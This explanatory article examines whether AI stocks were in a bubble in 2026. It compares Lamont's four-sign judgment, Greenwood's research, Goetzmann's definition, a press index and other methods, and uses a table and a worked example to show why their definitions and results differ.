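Owen Lamont looks for four signs of a bubble: overvaluation, bubble beliefs, heavy sales of new stock, and inflows of new money. In January 2026 he thought three of the four were present but that companies were still buying back their own shares. He treats company executives as the "smart money", so he took the buybacks to mean that stocks were not yet badly overpriced. By November companies had become net sellers of their own shares, which led to his 70% estimate.

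The 70% is Lamont's judgment rather than the result of a formula. Its weak point is the new sign, companies selling shares. They might sell because they think the price is too high, or because they need money for data centers. Meta, for example, planned to raise nearly $98 billion in equity to pay for its AI spending. Asked which explanation he favored, Lamont said he wasn't sure and that it could be both. The need for money is much less worrying, because a company can need money even when its shares are fairly priced.

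Lamont thought the market might be overvalued but not "absurdly" so. He said he would be more certain if Anthropic's listing succeeded and hundreds of smaller companies followed, at a rate of about five a week. Anthropic listed the day after Fortune published his comments, but hundreds of smaller companies had not followed.

Inflows may already have been reversing. In a November Bank of America survey, fund managers reported their biggest one-month cut in technology holdings since 2006. The net share of managers holding more technology than their benchmark fell from 37% to 12%. This is consistent with Lamont, since investors often pull out as a bubble bursts. But they also pull out when they learn that a company will earn less than they had hoped.

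### What Greenwood has said about AI

Robin Greenwood doesn't appear to have said publicly whether AI stocks are in a bubble. In an NPR report on that question, excerpted by Briefly, he discussed his research and described a bubble as a market that gets carried away. That description concerns investors' state of mind, which the two thresholds don't measure.

The NPR report also stresses that about half of the episodes that looked like bubbles were not. Its examples are aircraft stocks in the 1950s, entertainment stocks in the 1960s and healthcare stocks in the late 1970s, all of which more than doubled and then kept rising. Saying that these episodes were not bubbles goes slightly too far, because an industry that did not crash within two years could still have been overpriced, as home builders probably were in 2005.

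### Why the methods disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of a bubble. The table lists each method's definition and its result for AI.

| Method | What counts as a bubble | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Short version of the test | A doubling, then a 40% fall | Burst for chips on November 20, using daily prices |
| Goetzmann and colleagues | A boom that loses its whole gain | Not met by chips, almost met by Oracle |
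| Wells and Sarkar | Sustained bubble-like behavior in a share price | Some companies but not the sector, up to April 2026 |
| Press index | Unusually strong warnings from journalists | 97%, or about 40% on two other models, for September 2026 |
| Lamont | Overvaluation, beliefs, share sales and inflows | 70% in November 2026 |
| Krugman and Baker | Prices too high for plausible future profits | A bubble, though Krugman is not certain |

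Suppose an industry's index rises from 100 to 250 in two years and then falls to 140. It has dropped 44%, so it passes the short version of the test. It doesn't meet Goetzmann's definition, because it is still 40% above its starting point. Krugman and Baker would need to know what the companies were really worth. If the right price at the peak was 250 and bad news then reduced it to 140, there was never a bubble. If the right price was always 60, there was a bubble, and the index still has to fall by more than half. Baker took roughly this second view of AI in November, when he called the plunge "a good beginning".

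The methods also cover different groups of stocks. Alphabet can be overpriced while the average AI company is not, and the whole market can be expensive because of a few very large companies. Wells and Sarkar's finding that the sector was not in a bubble is therefore compatible with Lamont's view that the American market probably was.

The result also depends on when the test is applied. Between April and November, chip stocks rose to a record and then fell more than 40%, measured by daily prices, while companies switched from buying back shares to selling them. Two people could apply the same method correctly a few months apart and reach opposite conclusions.

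The percentages can't be averaged, because they are probabilities of different things. The 97% is a statistical estimate, based on news articles, of the probability that AI stocks were in a bubble in September. Lamont's 70% is one expert's degree of belief. The 53% in "Bubbles for Fama" is the share of past run-ups that were followed by a 40% fall in prices, whether or not the stocks had been overpriced.
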